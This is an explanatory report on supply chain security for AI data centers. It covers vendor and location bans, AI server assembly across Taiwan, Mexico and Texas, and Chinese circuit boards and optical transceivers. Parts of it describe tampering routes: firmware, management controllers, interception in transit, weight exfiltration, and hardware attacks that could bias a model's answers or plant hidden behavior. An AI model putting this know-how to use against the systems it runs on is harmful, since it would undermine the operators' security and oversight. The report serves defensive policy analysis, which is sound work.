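# Bans on distrusted hardware vendors and the geographic concentration of AI server assembly

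## What restrictions on vendors and locations are meant to prevent

Since the early 2010s, a growing number of governments have barred network and computing equipment from makers they distrust, most of them Chinese. The best known is Huawei, which the United States and Britain have moved to shut out of their mobile networks. Officials fear that a foreign state could spy on users through the equipment or switch it off in a crisis.

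The same fear now applies to the data centers that train and run AI models. US agencies have begun banning certain foreign-made data center equipment, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. But a few Taiwanese companies assemble most AI servers, and they use Chinese parts and factories, so it is unclear what banning a particular company or country would keep out.

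Restrictions on vendors and locations are meant to prevent tampering with frontier clusters, which are large groups of linked AI servers that train or run the most capable AI models. Tampering is a deliberate, hidden change to hardware or its firmware, before or after delivery. Firmware is the software stored inside a hardware part to start and control it.

### One server, from design to operation

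An AI server now usually arrives as part of a rack. According to NVIDIA, its GB300 NVL72 is a liquid-cooled rack with 36 general-purpose processors and 72 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. A rack of the next generation, Vera Rubin, has about a million components, according to a CNBC video cited in Zuhair's *Here's a Look at One of the World's Most Complex AI Systems*. NVIDIA (2026) counted hundreds of companies involved in building it, 150 of them in Taiwan, with more than 350 factories in 30 countries, which is probably more than any buyer could monitor.

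Nvidia designs the GPUs and the rack that its partners build. Cloud companies used to alter such designs, but SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that Vera Rubin leaves them much less room to do so. More uniform machines should be easier to compare with a known good copy, but the same weakness can also be present in many clusters at once.

TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's GPUs, companies such as Micron make the servers' memory, and many smaller firms supply bare circuit boards, capacitors, connectors and cables. Some supply optical transceivers, the plug-in modules that convert electrical signals to light and back at each end of a fiber link.

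Contract manufacturers, such as Foxconn and Quanta, build (and often design) servers that other companies use or sell under their own names. They mount the parts on the server boards, including the management controller, a small separate computer that lets operators control the server remotely, even when it is off.

Factory staff also load the firmware, which comes from several companies. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists firmware in the management controller, startup code, network cards, GPUs and storage controllers. Firmware runs beneath the operating system with high privileges, and it survives reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk.

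Next, workers fit the boards into a finished server (level 10 in the trade's terms) and cable the servers into a rack (level 11). QCT, Quanta's server arm, described GB300 machines going through system tests at both levels before the first shipment. This last stage can happen far from the board factory. Wistron, another Taiwanese contract manufacturer, builds Nvidia systems at a plant in Texas. The brand on a server is also a poor guide to who assembled it and where. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* names Dell and HPE as system builders alongside Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, but a server with a well-known American brand may well have come from a Taiwanese company's factory.

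Freight companies and warehouses hold the rack on its way to the data center, where the operator's staff or contractors install it. *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that by July 2026 Vera Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle. AI developers rent much of their computing from companies like these, so a developer whose model is at risk may never handle the hardware.

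A data center continues to depend on its suppliers after the servers are installed. Hardware in a large AI data center fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson. Technicians keep replacing parts, and each spare has passed through its own series of factories and trucks. Vendors also keep issuing firmware updates for as long as they support the machines.

### Five routes into a cluster

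An adversary could gain access to a cluster through its equipment by ordering the vendor to help, using an insider at a factory or supplier, intercepting hardware in transit, abusing updates or remote maintenance, or exploiting an unintentional security flaw.

People who argue for a ban usually have in mind a government ordering the vendor to cooperate. RAND, an American research institute, noted in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* that a government may compel suppliers by law or have secret agreements with them. The classic case is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought the company and for decades read classified messages from dozens of countries. A cooperating vendor is about the worst case for a defender, since the vendor writes the firmware, issues the updates and tells customers what a genuine product looks like. Crypto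 AG is an awkward precedent for bans, though, because its customers were buying from a neutral country, and a rule against distrusted nationalities would have allowed the machines.

Tampering by an insider differs in that the company is also a victim. Guo and Tomlinson warn that hostile actors, including nation-states, target servers, accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) and network gear to install backdoors, steal designs or prepare sabotage. An intelligence service doesn't need to find a disloyal worker because, as RAND points out, a recruiter can pretend to be anyone and invent a story that suits the employee's beliefs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states, extends the concern to the chip plant, because a backdoor added during manufacturing can bypass every other protection.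 Most organizations can ignore that possibility, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it becomes highly relevant when the adversary is a top-tier state, and the defender then needs confidence in every company along the chip supply chain.

Attackers can intercept and alter hardware in transit without the maker's help. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked, and that the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describe US National Security Agency staff opening shipments of network equipment, altering it and sending it on. AI hardware is also exposed in transit. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, from October 2026, describes thieves who break into accounts, fake GPS signals and steal equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Tampering is harder than theft because the equipment must still arrive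 on time and look untouched, but criminals who can take control of a truckload can already do part of what tampering requires.

An adversary can use updates and remote maintenance to get into equipment after delivery. In the SolarWinds attack, hackers compromised the updates of a widely used network management product, made by an American company that nobody had reason to ban, and through them reached Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and much of the US government. Maintenance staff can also give an adversary access. RAND cites a Yahoo News report that the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear program set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the enrichment plant at Natanz. In an AI cluster, the management controllers are the obvious concern because they are designed to let people change settings and install firmware remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security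 Standards for AI* warns that a break-in at this level can spread across a cluster.

An ordinary flaw, unlike tampering, is a maker's mistake that an attacker finds. One example is CVE-2024-54085, a vulnerability in management controller firmware from AMI, an American company whose code runs on boards from many server makers. Cybersecurity News notes that it is on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. RAND's examples include a breach at the hardware maker Gigabyte that revealed firmware flaws in millions of data center servers. Osborne (2026), in *AI’s hidden attack surface*, adds GPU memory exploits and counterfeit chips. Counterfeits are an odd case because the motive is usually fraud, but a fake part has skipped any checks the real maker performs.

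Accidental security flaws can make a ban on a distrusted vendor more or less useful. If a banned company writes unusually careless firmware, removing its products makes a network safer even if its government never asked it for anything. If the replacement's firmware is just as careless, the ban does not hinder an attacker who relied on flaws. Investigators who find a hole often cannot tell whether someone left it there on purpose, which makes much of the evidence about particular vendors hard to interpret.

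Nobody outside the intelligence services knows how often adversaries use each route. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about how feasible supply chain attacks are. Many of those with a national security background said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. A short list of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that the attacks are rare, though it isn't evidence that they are common either.

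### What an attacker would want

Thiergart and colleagues describe the defender's goals in the usual computer security terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. For a frontier cluster, this means preventing theft of secrets, corruption of results, and disruption. An attacker needs a different kind of access for each of these, so different parts of the machine become suspect.

The most valuable secret is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A thief needs to read the weights where they are not encrypted and then get a very large file out of the building. The second step is harder to hide. For example, sending one terabyte takes 80 seconds over a 100-gigabit link, but about 93 days over a link that hardware limits to one megabit per second. The draft standard therefore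 puts a physical cap on outbound traffic, which is supposed to hold even if nobody notices the theft. The cap works only if the weights are much bigger than whatever the cluster legitimately has to send out. A stolen encryption key is small enough to get out under any such cap, but it is useful only to someone who can also get the encrypted weights.

Disruption requires much less of an attacker, who only has to stop or damage machines. A cap on outbound data doesn't prevent this, because no data needs to leave the building. According to Guo and Tomlinson, a single failed server can set off a cascade that halts a training run of several weeks. Management controllers can turn servers off, which is enough to cause such a failure. Even equipment that never handles the model's data, such as power and cooling systems, is a possible target.

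An attacker's subtlest aim is to corrupt a model's results. In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium argued that altered firmware or system software could bias a running model, for instance to write code with a particular security weakness (Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*). On the same day CNN reported research on how hacked AI hardware can make chatbots give dangerous answers (Lyngaas, 2026, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*). Eclypsium sells protection against firmware attacks, and its argument assumes that the attacker already controls part of the machine. But the general idea is also supported by experiments, cited by Guo and Tomlinson, in which an attack on GPU memory badly reduced a model's accuracy.

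Reducing accuracy is a crude form of attack, however. To steer a model toward a chosen behavior, an attacker must be able to change its data or calculations and must know a lot about the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers a related danger, interference with a model's development to plant hidden behavior, and finds that nobody has established whether this is feasible in practice. (The report also calls this "tampering", but in a different sense from hardware tampering.) Small errors could be easy to overlook. Defective chips already pass factory tests and produce wrong arithmetic without warning, so an engineer who sees odd results could attribute them to a defect.

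### Three kinds of remedy

A vendor restriction excludes products because of who made them. For example, Section 889 of a 2018 US law bars federal agencies from buying certain telecom and surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese companies, and from contracting with businesses that use it.

A location restriction excludes products because of where they were made. Leong (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Prepares Massive Ban On Chinese Data Center Tech* that in August 2026 the Trump administration was drafting a policy to halt imports of Chinese-made data center components.

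Assurance is evidence from inspection, testing or cryptographic checks that a particular product is what it should be. NIST's *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (2022) demonstrates one method for laptops and servers. The vendor stores information about the machine's parts inside the machine, and the buyer uses software tools to check the machine against it on delivery. Thiergart and colleagues would go further by having buyers test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, and examine critical hardware with X-rays and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterward.

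Restrictions on vendors and on locations are easy to confuse because both usually target China, but they cover different products. A ban on Chinese-made goods would block a server board that a Taiwanese company makes in China, but a ban on Chinese vendors would not. The reverse is true of a board that a Chinese company makes in Mexico. A single legal instrument can also impose both kinds of restriction. The Federal Communications Commission's Covered List, which identifies equipment and services that US authorities judge an unacceptable security risk, began in 2021 with named Chinese companies and has since added some equipment because of its foreign origin.

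Assurance involves checking the machine itself rather than who made it or where. In the method that NIST demonstrated, the buyer compares the machine with reference information from the vendor. A match shows that nobody swapped a recorded part after the vendor made the record. But if the vendor is the adversary, the record will match the machine the vendor altered.

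## Who assembles AI servers, and where

Officials have to know who made a server to apply a vendor restriction, and where it was made to apply a location restriction. Neither is obvious for an AI server, because several companies could count as its maker and the exporting country may have contributed only a few percent of its value.

### Designers, builders, brands and cloud companies

Server brands such as HP and Dell used to design their machines with Intel, and customers picked from a catalog. According to TechSpot's *Bending metal*, the big cloud companies then became rich and skilled enough to design their own servers. They largely bypassed the brands and took their designs to contract manufacturers. There are hundreds of these manufacturers, but the largest (Compal, Foxconn, Inventec, Quanta and Wistron) are all Taiwanese.

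The same manufacturers build servers for competing cloud companies. According to IEEE ComSoc's *How it works*, Quanta supplies Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle; Foxconn supplies Google and Amazon; and Wiwynn, a Wistron subsidiary, supplies Microsoft and Meta. An insider at one manufacturer might therefore reach the clusters of several customers.

Much of the design work for AI servers has moved again, this time to Nvidia. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin* that cloud companies can still substitute their own versions of only three parts of a compute tray, the flat server that slides into the rack. These are the power module, the main network module and the management modules. Large clouds usually have their own management design, but smaller ones have less capacity to customize, so a backdoor in a standard management module would probably threaten them more.

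Contract manufacturers also buy chips directly from Nvidia, so the company that pays Nvidia is often not the one that will use the GPUs. Nvidia estimates that in its 2026 fiscal year, 76% of data center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan came from orders for American and European end customers. A Taiwanese company may therefore temporarily own GPUs bound for an American cluster.

### From bare chassis to working cluster

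The industry numbers the stages of assembly from 1 to 12, though companies draw the lines in different places. In Gigabyte's *Server Manufacturing Levels*, level 6 is a chassis with a motherboard, power supply and cooling, but without a full set of processors and memory. To finish the server (level 10), workers often load an operating system as well as firmware, and they run the machine under heavy load to expose faults. When they build the rack (level 11), they make the firmware versions match across all the devices. At level 12, they join several racks into a cluster and install firmware and software again. Workers have a legitimate reason to rewrite firmware at each of these last three levels, so a malicious change would not look out of place.

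Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, a current example, has 18 compute trays and nine trays of switches that connect the GPUs. Each compute tray contains two main boards, each with two GPUs and a general-purpose processor. Wistron and Foxconn make most of these boards, according to Chu and colleagues, who call board production alone "level 6". The board factories now also attach the cooling plates, a step previously done at level 10.

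The next step is to put the boards into trays. In the previous generation, cables inside the tray were the main cause of assembly failures, so Nvidia removed them and made the modules plug into each other. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says this has cut the time it takes to assemble a tray from two hours to five minutes. Only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron can automate the job. Smaller companies either have one of the three make their trays or assemble them without automation. Many firms then put the trays into racks.

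NVIDIA names 29 companies that produce Vera Rubin systems or the storage and software for them. Having so many to choose from may protect customers less than they expect, because two different brands of rack may well contain boards from the same manufacturer and trays from the same automated line.

The stages can also take place on different continents. Wiwynn's *Supply Chain Topology*, a diagram of the company's operations, shows board and chassis work in Tainan, Taiwan, and in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. Final assembly and rack testing happen in Mexico, Czechia and Johor Bahru. A Wiwynn rack in a Texas data center could therefore have been assembled in Mexico with boards from Tainan.

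Not every company splits the work this way. Kelly's *Taiwan firms key to nearshoring and reshoring to support AI boom*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, reports that Foxconn chose Guadalajara for the world's largest plant making Nvidia's GB200 superchip, a module that combines GPUs with a general-purpose processor. Mexico's exports of server boards and other server parts rose from roughly $2 billion in 2023 to $9.2 billion in 2025. Some of the earlier, more delicate work has clearly left Asia too, although nobody has published a plant-by-plant account for the Vera Rubin boards.

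### What the market shares count

The best-known estimate of Taiwan's position is in *Global Server Supply Chain Status and Analysis*, from the research firm DIGITIMES. It put six Taiwanese companies (Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn, Inventec and Mitac) at 79.2% of world server shipments in the last quarter of 2023 and forecast 82.6% by the first quarter of 2025. The estimate includes servers of every kind, so a cheap web server counts as much as an AI server that costs many times more. It also includes servers these companies build outside Taiwan, so it does not show how many are made there.

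The most recent figures for AI servers come from Foxconn (formally Hon Hai) itself. Focus Taiwan's *Foxconn expects Q1 AI server rack shipments to grow at rapid pace* (2026) put the company's share at roughly 40% in March 2026, and DIGITIMES's *Foxconn tops 40% AI server share, CPO leadership in sight* reported that Foxconn claimed more than 40% by May. In July, however, The Next Web's *Nvidia supplier Hon Hai posts 40% sales jump on AI server demand* described the 40% as a share of AI rack assembly. Shares of servers, racks and revenue are different measures, so the figures show that Foxconn is a very large AI server maker but can't be used to track small changes from year to year.

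In late 2025, Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, said the company could make 1,000 AI racks a week, as reported in *Foxconn can make 1,000 AI racks a week*. If all of them were 72-GPU Nvidia racks, that would be 72,000 GPUs a week from one contract manufacturer.

### How Mexico overtook Taiwan

The Mexican bank Banamex calculated that China's share of US purchases of computer equipment fell from 60.4% in 2017 to 2% in the first half of 2026, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. Taiwan and Mexico took over almost all of China's lost share.

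Mexico first passed Taiwan as a source of US server imports in May 2026, though its lead may not last. Mexico supplied nearly 40% of these imports in the second quarter, but Taiwan was still slightly ahead over the first half of the year, with 36% to Mexico's 34.5%. An August Financial Times article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Mexico (Taiwan) fact of the day* (2026), also puts Taiwan ahead for the year so far, at $53.5 billion to $46.9 billion. Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub* gives the period for Mexico's $46.9 billion as January to May.

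Banamex's dollar totals for the first half, $72.2 billion for Taiwan and $60.4 billion for Mexico, differ by about a fifth, but the market shares are only 1.5 points apart, so the totals and shares probably cover different products. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Picture This* (2026) gives a much higher total for Mexico's server exports in the same six months, $82.9 billion, with more than 90% going to the United States. Definitions could explain much of the difference, since the usual customs heading for computers includes laptops. All the sources show the same direction and roughly the same size of change.

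Most AI server assembly in Mexico happens in Ciudad Juárez, across the border from El Paso, and in Jalisco, the state around Guadalajara. Juárez already had Taiwanese factories making simpler electronics. New lines there turn parts from Asia into racks weighing more than two tonnes, which trucks then carry over the border (Smith and Murray 2026, *شحنة خوادم تساوي 1000 سيارة*, an Arabic version of the Financial Times article). By Kelly's figures, Juárez's home state, Chihuahua, accounted for almost two-thirds of Mexico's computer exports in 2024. EMSNow's *Mexico’s soaring tech exports have taken the lead over the automotive sector* puts Chihuahua's share for 2025 at 46% and Jalisco's at 23%.

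### Very little of the value is Mexican

The Swiss bank UBS estimates that imports make up more than 95% of the inputs in Mexican computers and other electronics, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico in Numbers*. Fernando Alba, Chihuahua's deputy economy minister, told the Financial Times that Mexico could realistically aspire to between 3% and 7% local content in a server, compared with 39% in a car. He was describing what Mexico might achieve, but later articles, including International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* (2026), have repeated his range as the current level.

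Some of the machines are already servers when they reach Mexico. According to S&P Global Market Intelligence, Mexico imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan in the first half of 2026, nearly double the amount for all of 2025 and about a third of what Mexico exported. Customs officers may well record partly finished machines as servers, and some of the imports presumably stayed in Mexican data centers. Even so, much of Mexico's trade appears to consist of finishing, testing and forwarding Taiwanese machines.

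The share of a server's value added locally is a poor guide to security, though. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog cites an estimate that chips account for as much as 95% of the value of an AI server rack, so an assembly plant in any country would add only a small percentage. But its workers handle every tray and may load the firmware, so the plant could be as useful to an adversary looking for an insider as the factory that made the boards.

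Fewer people work on the factory floor than before. The head of Pegatron in Mexico told Smith and Murray that one supervisor used to look after 10 to 20 workers and now looks after two to four. Automation should reduce the number of factory workers an intelligence service could recruit, but it also gives more power to whoever maintains the machines and their software.

### Why so few companies do the work

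In the 1990s, Taiwanese companies went from building other companies' products to designing them as well. Kelly puts their share of world server and notebook production at 80 to 90%. They also learned to move a complicated supply chain abroad, first to China and later to Southeast Asia and Mexico. Acer opened the first Taiwanese plant in Juárez in 1998. When cloud companies wanted AI servers from North America, these manufacturers already had sites, suppliers and managers there.

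High upfront costs and low profits keep new competitors out. A manufacturer must pay for automated lines, test equipment and enough power to run finished racks, and if it buys the GPUs itself, it must also finance very expensive stock. Foxconn's net profit in 2025 was about 2.3% of its revenue, while NVIDIA (2026) reported a gross margin of 71.1% for its latest fiscal year (gross margin leaves out research and other overheads, so the real gap is narrower). Only a company with enormous volume can stay in business on margins like Foxconn's, which also leave little money for security work that no customer has agreed to pay for.

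Nvidia shares a standard layout for trays and racks, called MGX, and expects more than 50 partners to support the Vera Rubin version. The shared layout makes it easier for small firms to enter the business, because they don't have to design their own racks. During the Blackwell generation, many firms bought boards from Nvidia and built their own trays. Vera Rubin trays are simpler to assemble, but only three manufacturers can automate the work, so the biggest orders will probably go to them.

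### Tariffs, and the plants in Texas

American cloud companies wanted assembly closer to home, and the International Economic Law and Policy Blog reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia encouraged Taiwanese manufacturers to set up in Mexico. A container that lands at Los Angeles can be in Juárez in less than two days. Most AI servers from Mexico also enter the United States duty-free under the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. The agreement sets no minimum for North American parts in these products, so a company can import nearly every component from Asia and still avoid the tariff. A company could just as easily satisfy a security rule based only on the country of final assembly.

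Mexico's role in assembling AI servers is less secure than it was. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened the country with a 30% tariff, then gave it a 90-day reprieve, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan Is Rewiring North America’s AI Hardware Chain* (2025). In 2026 the administration refused to extend the USMCA for 16 years and chose annual reviews instead. eNCA's *AI boom lifts Mexico tech exports, complicating Trump trade goals* (2026) warns that Trump could come to see the Chinese and Taiwanese components in Mexican servers as a back door into the American market. The main reason to doubt that he will impose a tariff is that it would raise the price of equipment that American AI companies badly want.

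Manufacturers have responded by building on both sides of the border.

| Company | Plants in Mexico | Plans announced for Texas in 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxconn | State of Chihuahua; Guadalajara | AI server production | Kelly |
| Wistron and Wiwynn | Juárez (Wiwynn) | AI server production (Wistron); $150 million plant in El Paso County (Wiwynn) | Kelly |
| Inventec | Juárez, with another $450 million announced in August 2026 | AI server production | Kelly; Mexico News Daily |
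| Pegatron | Juárez, five plants | AI server production | Kelly; Smith and Murray |
| Quanta | Monterrey area, with $1 billion committed | – | Kelly; The Diplomat |

The Texas plants of Inventec, Wistron and Pegatron were their first manufacturing operations in the United States. Taiwanese firms disclosed about $5.3 billion of planned investment in the state in 2025, although Kelly cautions that companies don't always build what they announce. Foxconn has the largest plans. According to Outlook Business' *Foxconn Eyes ‘High Double-Digit’ AI Server Growth; Focus on Production Capacity*, it intends to raise its American output to 2,000 AI racks a week, twice the whole company's capacity in late 2025.

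Texas plants bring the last stages of assembly under American law and make it easier for customers to inspect the work or vet the staff. But Kelly expects these plants to depend on the Mexican factories for parts, and The Diplomat predicts that companies will make their more sensitive products in the United States and their high-volume products in Mexico.

So far, mostly final assembly, rack integration and testing have moved to North America, along with some work on boards, cables and cooling. Most chips still come from Asia, although TSMC's factories in Arizona may eventually supply some of them. Banamex analysts quoted by Mexico News Daily say that design, technological integration and supply chain coordination also remain concentrated in Asia. That work determines what goes into a server and what counts as a correctly built one.

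### Southeast Asia and the mainland

Southeast Asia has taken some of the work that left China. Vietnam is now the third-largest supplier of servers to the United States, after Taiwan and Mexico. Kelly puts total Taiwanese investment in Vietnam at more than $40 billion. DIGITIMES lists Taiwan, mainland China, Vietnam, Singapore and Thailand among the important Asian locations for server production.

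China is still on that list because Taiwanese manufacturers expanded there. Their mainland investment peaked in 2010 at more than $14.5 billion, roughly 85% of what Taiwanese companies invested abroad that year. The share fell to about a third by 2020 and was below 10% in 2024 and 2025. These figures cover only new investment, so a factory that opened in 2010 can still be running without appearing in the later figures. Kelly notes that the companies retain significant production in China.

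China is a much larger computer exporter worldwide than US import figures suggest. Its computer exports fell by 6.2% in 2025 but were still worth $150.7 billion, according to Opportimes (2026). Taiwan, which overtook China that year, exported $183.5 billion, according to The Rio Times. Tapia (2026), in *México casi duplica su peso exportador en bienes para la IA*, reports that Taiwan, China and Hong Kong together account for 42.5% of world exports of AI-related goods, and Mexico for 4.8%. China's 2% share of US computer imports therefore mostly reflects where final assembly takes place. Chinese circuit boards and optical modules can still reach American data centers inside machines assembled elsewhere.

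Some Taiwanese manufacturers also run part of their server business through mainland subsidiaries. Foxconn does this through Foxconn Industrial Internet, which makes servers and network equipment and has been listed on the Shanghai stock exchange since 2018. Quanta and Inventec have long had large plants in Shanghai. Foxconn employs hundreds of thousands of people on the mainland, but many of them make phones, so the headcount gives little indication of how many work on AI servers.

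The risk of tampering depends less on the number of assembly workers than on the location of the engineers who design boards, prepare firmware and write the factory's test software. Engineers in China can send their files to a plant in Juárez or Houston without any hardware leaving the country. A restriction based on the factory's location would not cover them. A vendor restriction might not cover them either, because the parent company is Taiwanese, even though the subsidiary that employs them is a Chinese company and must obey Chinese law.

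## Circuit boards, passive components and optical modules from China

Some Chinese parts inside a server assembled in Juárez or Houston are more worrying than others. A capacitor can hardly be used for spying, but an optical transceiver has its own firmware, and everything sent over its fiber link passes through it.

China could also stop selling a part. That would delay new clusters but wouldn't compromise existing ones, so it is a different risk from tampering, though politicians often treat the two as the same.

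### Circuit boards

A printed circuit board is a stack of copper wiring and insulating sheets that holds and connects chips. Boards for AI servers often have more than 20 layers because GPUs need so many fast connections and so much power.

American trade groups estimate the US share of world circuit board production at about 4%, down from around 30% in 2000. Factories in mainland China make more than half, but Taiwanese companies run many of them. By industry estimates, Chinese-owned and Taiwanese-owned companies each have roughly a third of the market. TTM, the largest American board maker, also has plants in China.

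A bare board has no chips, so it can't run code. Someone at the factory could still change the wiring, for instance by connecting a debugging port that the designers meant to leave disconnected, or by thinning a copper track so that it fails after months of heavy use. Hiding a chip between the layers is harder, because the chip needs power and a connection to a useful signal. The customer supplies the layout, so a laboratory can compare finished boards with it, using X-rays for the inner layers. That comparison would miss anything a compromised engineer had put in the layout itself.

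In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had put spy chips on server boards from Supermicro, an American company. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced such a board.

Congress has restricted only the military's purchases. Section 841 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 bars the Pentagon from acquiring certain circuit boards, bare or assembled, from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The ban was to start in January 2023, but a 2021 amendment delayed it to January 1, 2027. It covers boards for defense security systems, such as those for intelligence and weapons, and for other systems that the Pentagon marks as sensitive in a contract. Very small purchases are exempt, and the defense secretary can grant waivers.

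Because the law names countries, it mainly restricts where boards are made, and it would seem to allow a board from a Chinese company's factory in Thailand. The law also doesn't restrict which boards private companies buy for their own AI data centers.

### Capacitors and resistors

Capacitors steady the voltage when a GPU suddenly draws more power, and resistors limit currents and set voltages. They are called passive components because they don't amplify or process signals, and an AI server board can carry thousands of them. Murata of Japan and Samsung Electro-Mechanics of South Korea lead in ceramic capacitors, and Taiwan's Yageo is the largest maker of chip resistors. Chinese-owned companies make only a small share of advanced capacitors. But all three leaders have factories in China, so China's share must be higher when counted by factory location, though reliable figures for that share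 are hard to find.

A genuine capacitor or resistor cannot read or send data. But a bad batch can break computers, as faulty capacitors did in millions of desktop machines in the early 2000s, and an engineer would probably mistake a deliberate defect for poor quality.

In 2018 the security researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a tiny fake component that replaced a resistor near a server's management controller and altered the firmware as the controller read it. The device has to sit at one exact position on the board, so a worker who assembles boards could carry out this attack much more easily than a company that sells resistors by the reel.

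US regulators make a similar distinction between passive and active parts. In July 2026 the FCC decided to stop authorizing devices that contain "logic-bearing" hardware from companies barred by the Covered List. The rule does not cover passive parts such as resistors and capacitors, according to Dickinson Wright's *The FCC Looks Inside the Box*. It also applies only to hardware, not to software or firmware, according to Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules*. This is a considerable gap, because an attacker can change firmware without altering any part.

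### Who makes the transceivers

Optical links carry data farther than copper easily can, mainly between racks. A single cluster of Nvidia's GB200 systems needs nearly 18,500 transceivers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China’s Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026). TrendForce forecasts in *AI Optical Interconnect Boom Drives U.S. Firms to Expand Southeast Asia Outsourcing* (2026) that world shipments will more than triple, from 26.5 million in 2023 to over 92 million in 2026.

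The largest supplier of data communication optics is Zhongji Innolight, a Chinese company whose customers include Google and Nvidia. The Wire China (2026) reported that it made 90% of its 2025 revenue outside China. According to the research firm Cignal AI, Innolight had $2.6 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, or 34% of the $7.7 billion worldwide market. Eoptolink, also Chinese, came second with $1.1 billion, and suppliers headquartered in China took about 60% of the market altogether.

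Other firms' counts differ from this one because they measure different things. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) gives Innolight only a 27% share and ranks the American company Coherent second. LightCounting, cited in The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*, finds that Innolight and Eoptolink together have more than 60% of the market for the fastest modules. TrendForce's *China Accounts for 56% of Global Optical Module Manufacturing* (2026) measures factory capacity.

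| Source | What it counts | Innolight | All Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cignal AI | Revenue from data communication optics, first quarter of 2026 | 34% | About 60% |
| Counterpoint Research | Revenue from finished modules, 2025 | About 27% | About 60% |
| Counterpoint Research | Number of modules | – | Nearly two-thirds |
| LightCounting, in The Next Web | Modules of 800 gigabits per second and faster | Over 60% with Eoptolink | – |
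| TrendForce | Contract manufacturing capacity, 2026 | – | About 56% |

Timing probably explains most of the difference in Innolight's share. Cignal AI put it at 25% a year earlier, and Innolight's revenue has since doubled. Chinese companies have a higher share by number of modules than by revenue because their modules are cheaper on average. Counterpoint's two figures imply that they sell for about three-quarters of the price of other companies' modules. The LightCounting figure is the most relevant to a frontier cluster because AI clusters use the fastest modules.

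All these figures are based on the nationality of the company. TrendForce's estimate is for Chinese makers, although its headline appears to describe production in China. Innolight, which uses the brand TeraHop outside China, and Eoptolink have large production lines in Thailand, where they often do the final assembly and testing for American customers. Coherent makes some of its products in China, but the share of modules physically made there is still probably below 60%, though it is unclear by how much.

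### The draft ban

Reuters reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration was planning an import ban that would cover new models of Chinese transceivers, and that the FCC was drafting it. Officials wanted to prevent data theft, malware and disruption at US data centers, and hoped to publish the measure before the end of the year. Reuters' sources said the FCC might still change or drop it, according to FBC News' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026).

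Cignal AI doubted from the start that the ban would happen. The administration had exempted transceivers from its 2025 tariffs, and the Commerce Department had shelved restrictions on Chinese data center equipment after a trade truce with Beijing that October.

On August 13 the Information Technology Industry Council, a lobbying group, asked the FCC to leave transceivers off its blacklist. Within weeks, Microsoft and a few other companies met officials from the White House science office and the National Security Council. The meetings became public only in November, through a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026). The companies argued that a ban would slow data center construction and could cause the United States to lose its lead over China in AI. The lobbying group's general counsel, John Miller, said that AI chips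 the cloud companies had already bought could go unused without transceivers to connect them.

The House committee on China urged the FCC to go ahead, noting that the Pentagon lists Innolight as a Chinese military company. A bipartisan group of lawmakers proposed a much narrower restriction in September, introducing a bill to keep Chinese-made transceivers out of sensitive government systems, as reported in AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out of sensitive government* (2026). Its cosponsors include both senators from Pennsylvania, where Coherent has its headquarters, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *McCormick, Fetterman cosponsor bill to prevent Chinese-made optical transceivers from being used* (2026).

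That same month, some news reports, including *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (Kwon, 2026), said that the FCC's final equipment rules left out Chinese transceivers. Yet BTW Media includes transceivers among the parts that can fall under the July rule on logic-bearing hardware. The most likely explanation is that the rule applies only to parts from companies already on the Covered List, and Innolight and Eoptolink are not on it. If the FCC added these two companies, the same rule could also block new switches that contain their modules.

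By early December 2026, the FCC had not announced a ban. The version under discussion in November would cover only modules that carry 3.2 terabits per second, twice the speed of the fastest in use today.

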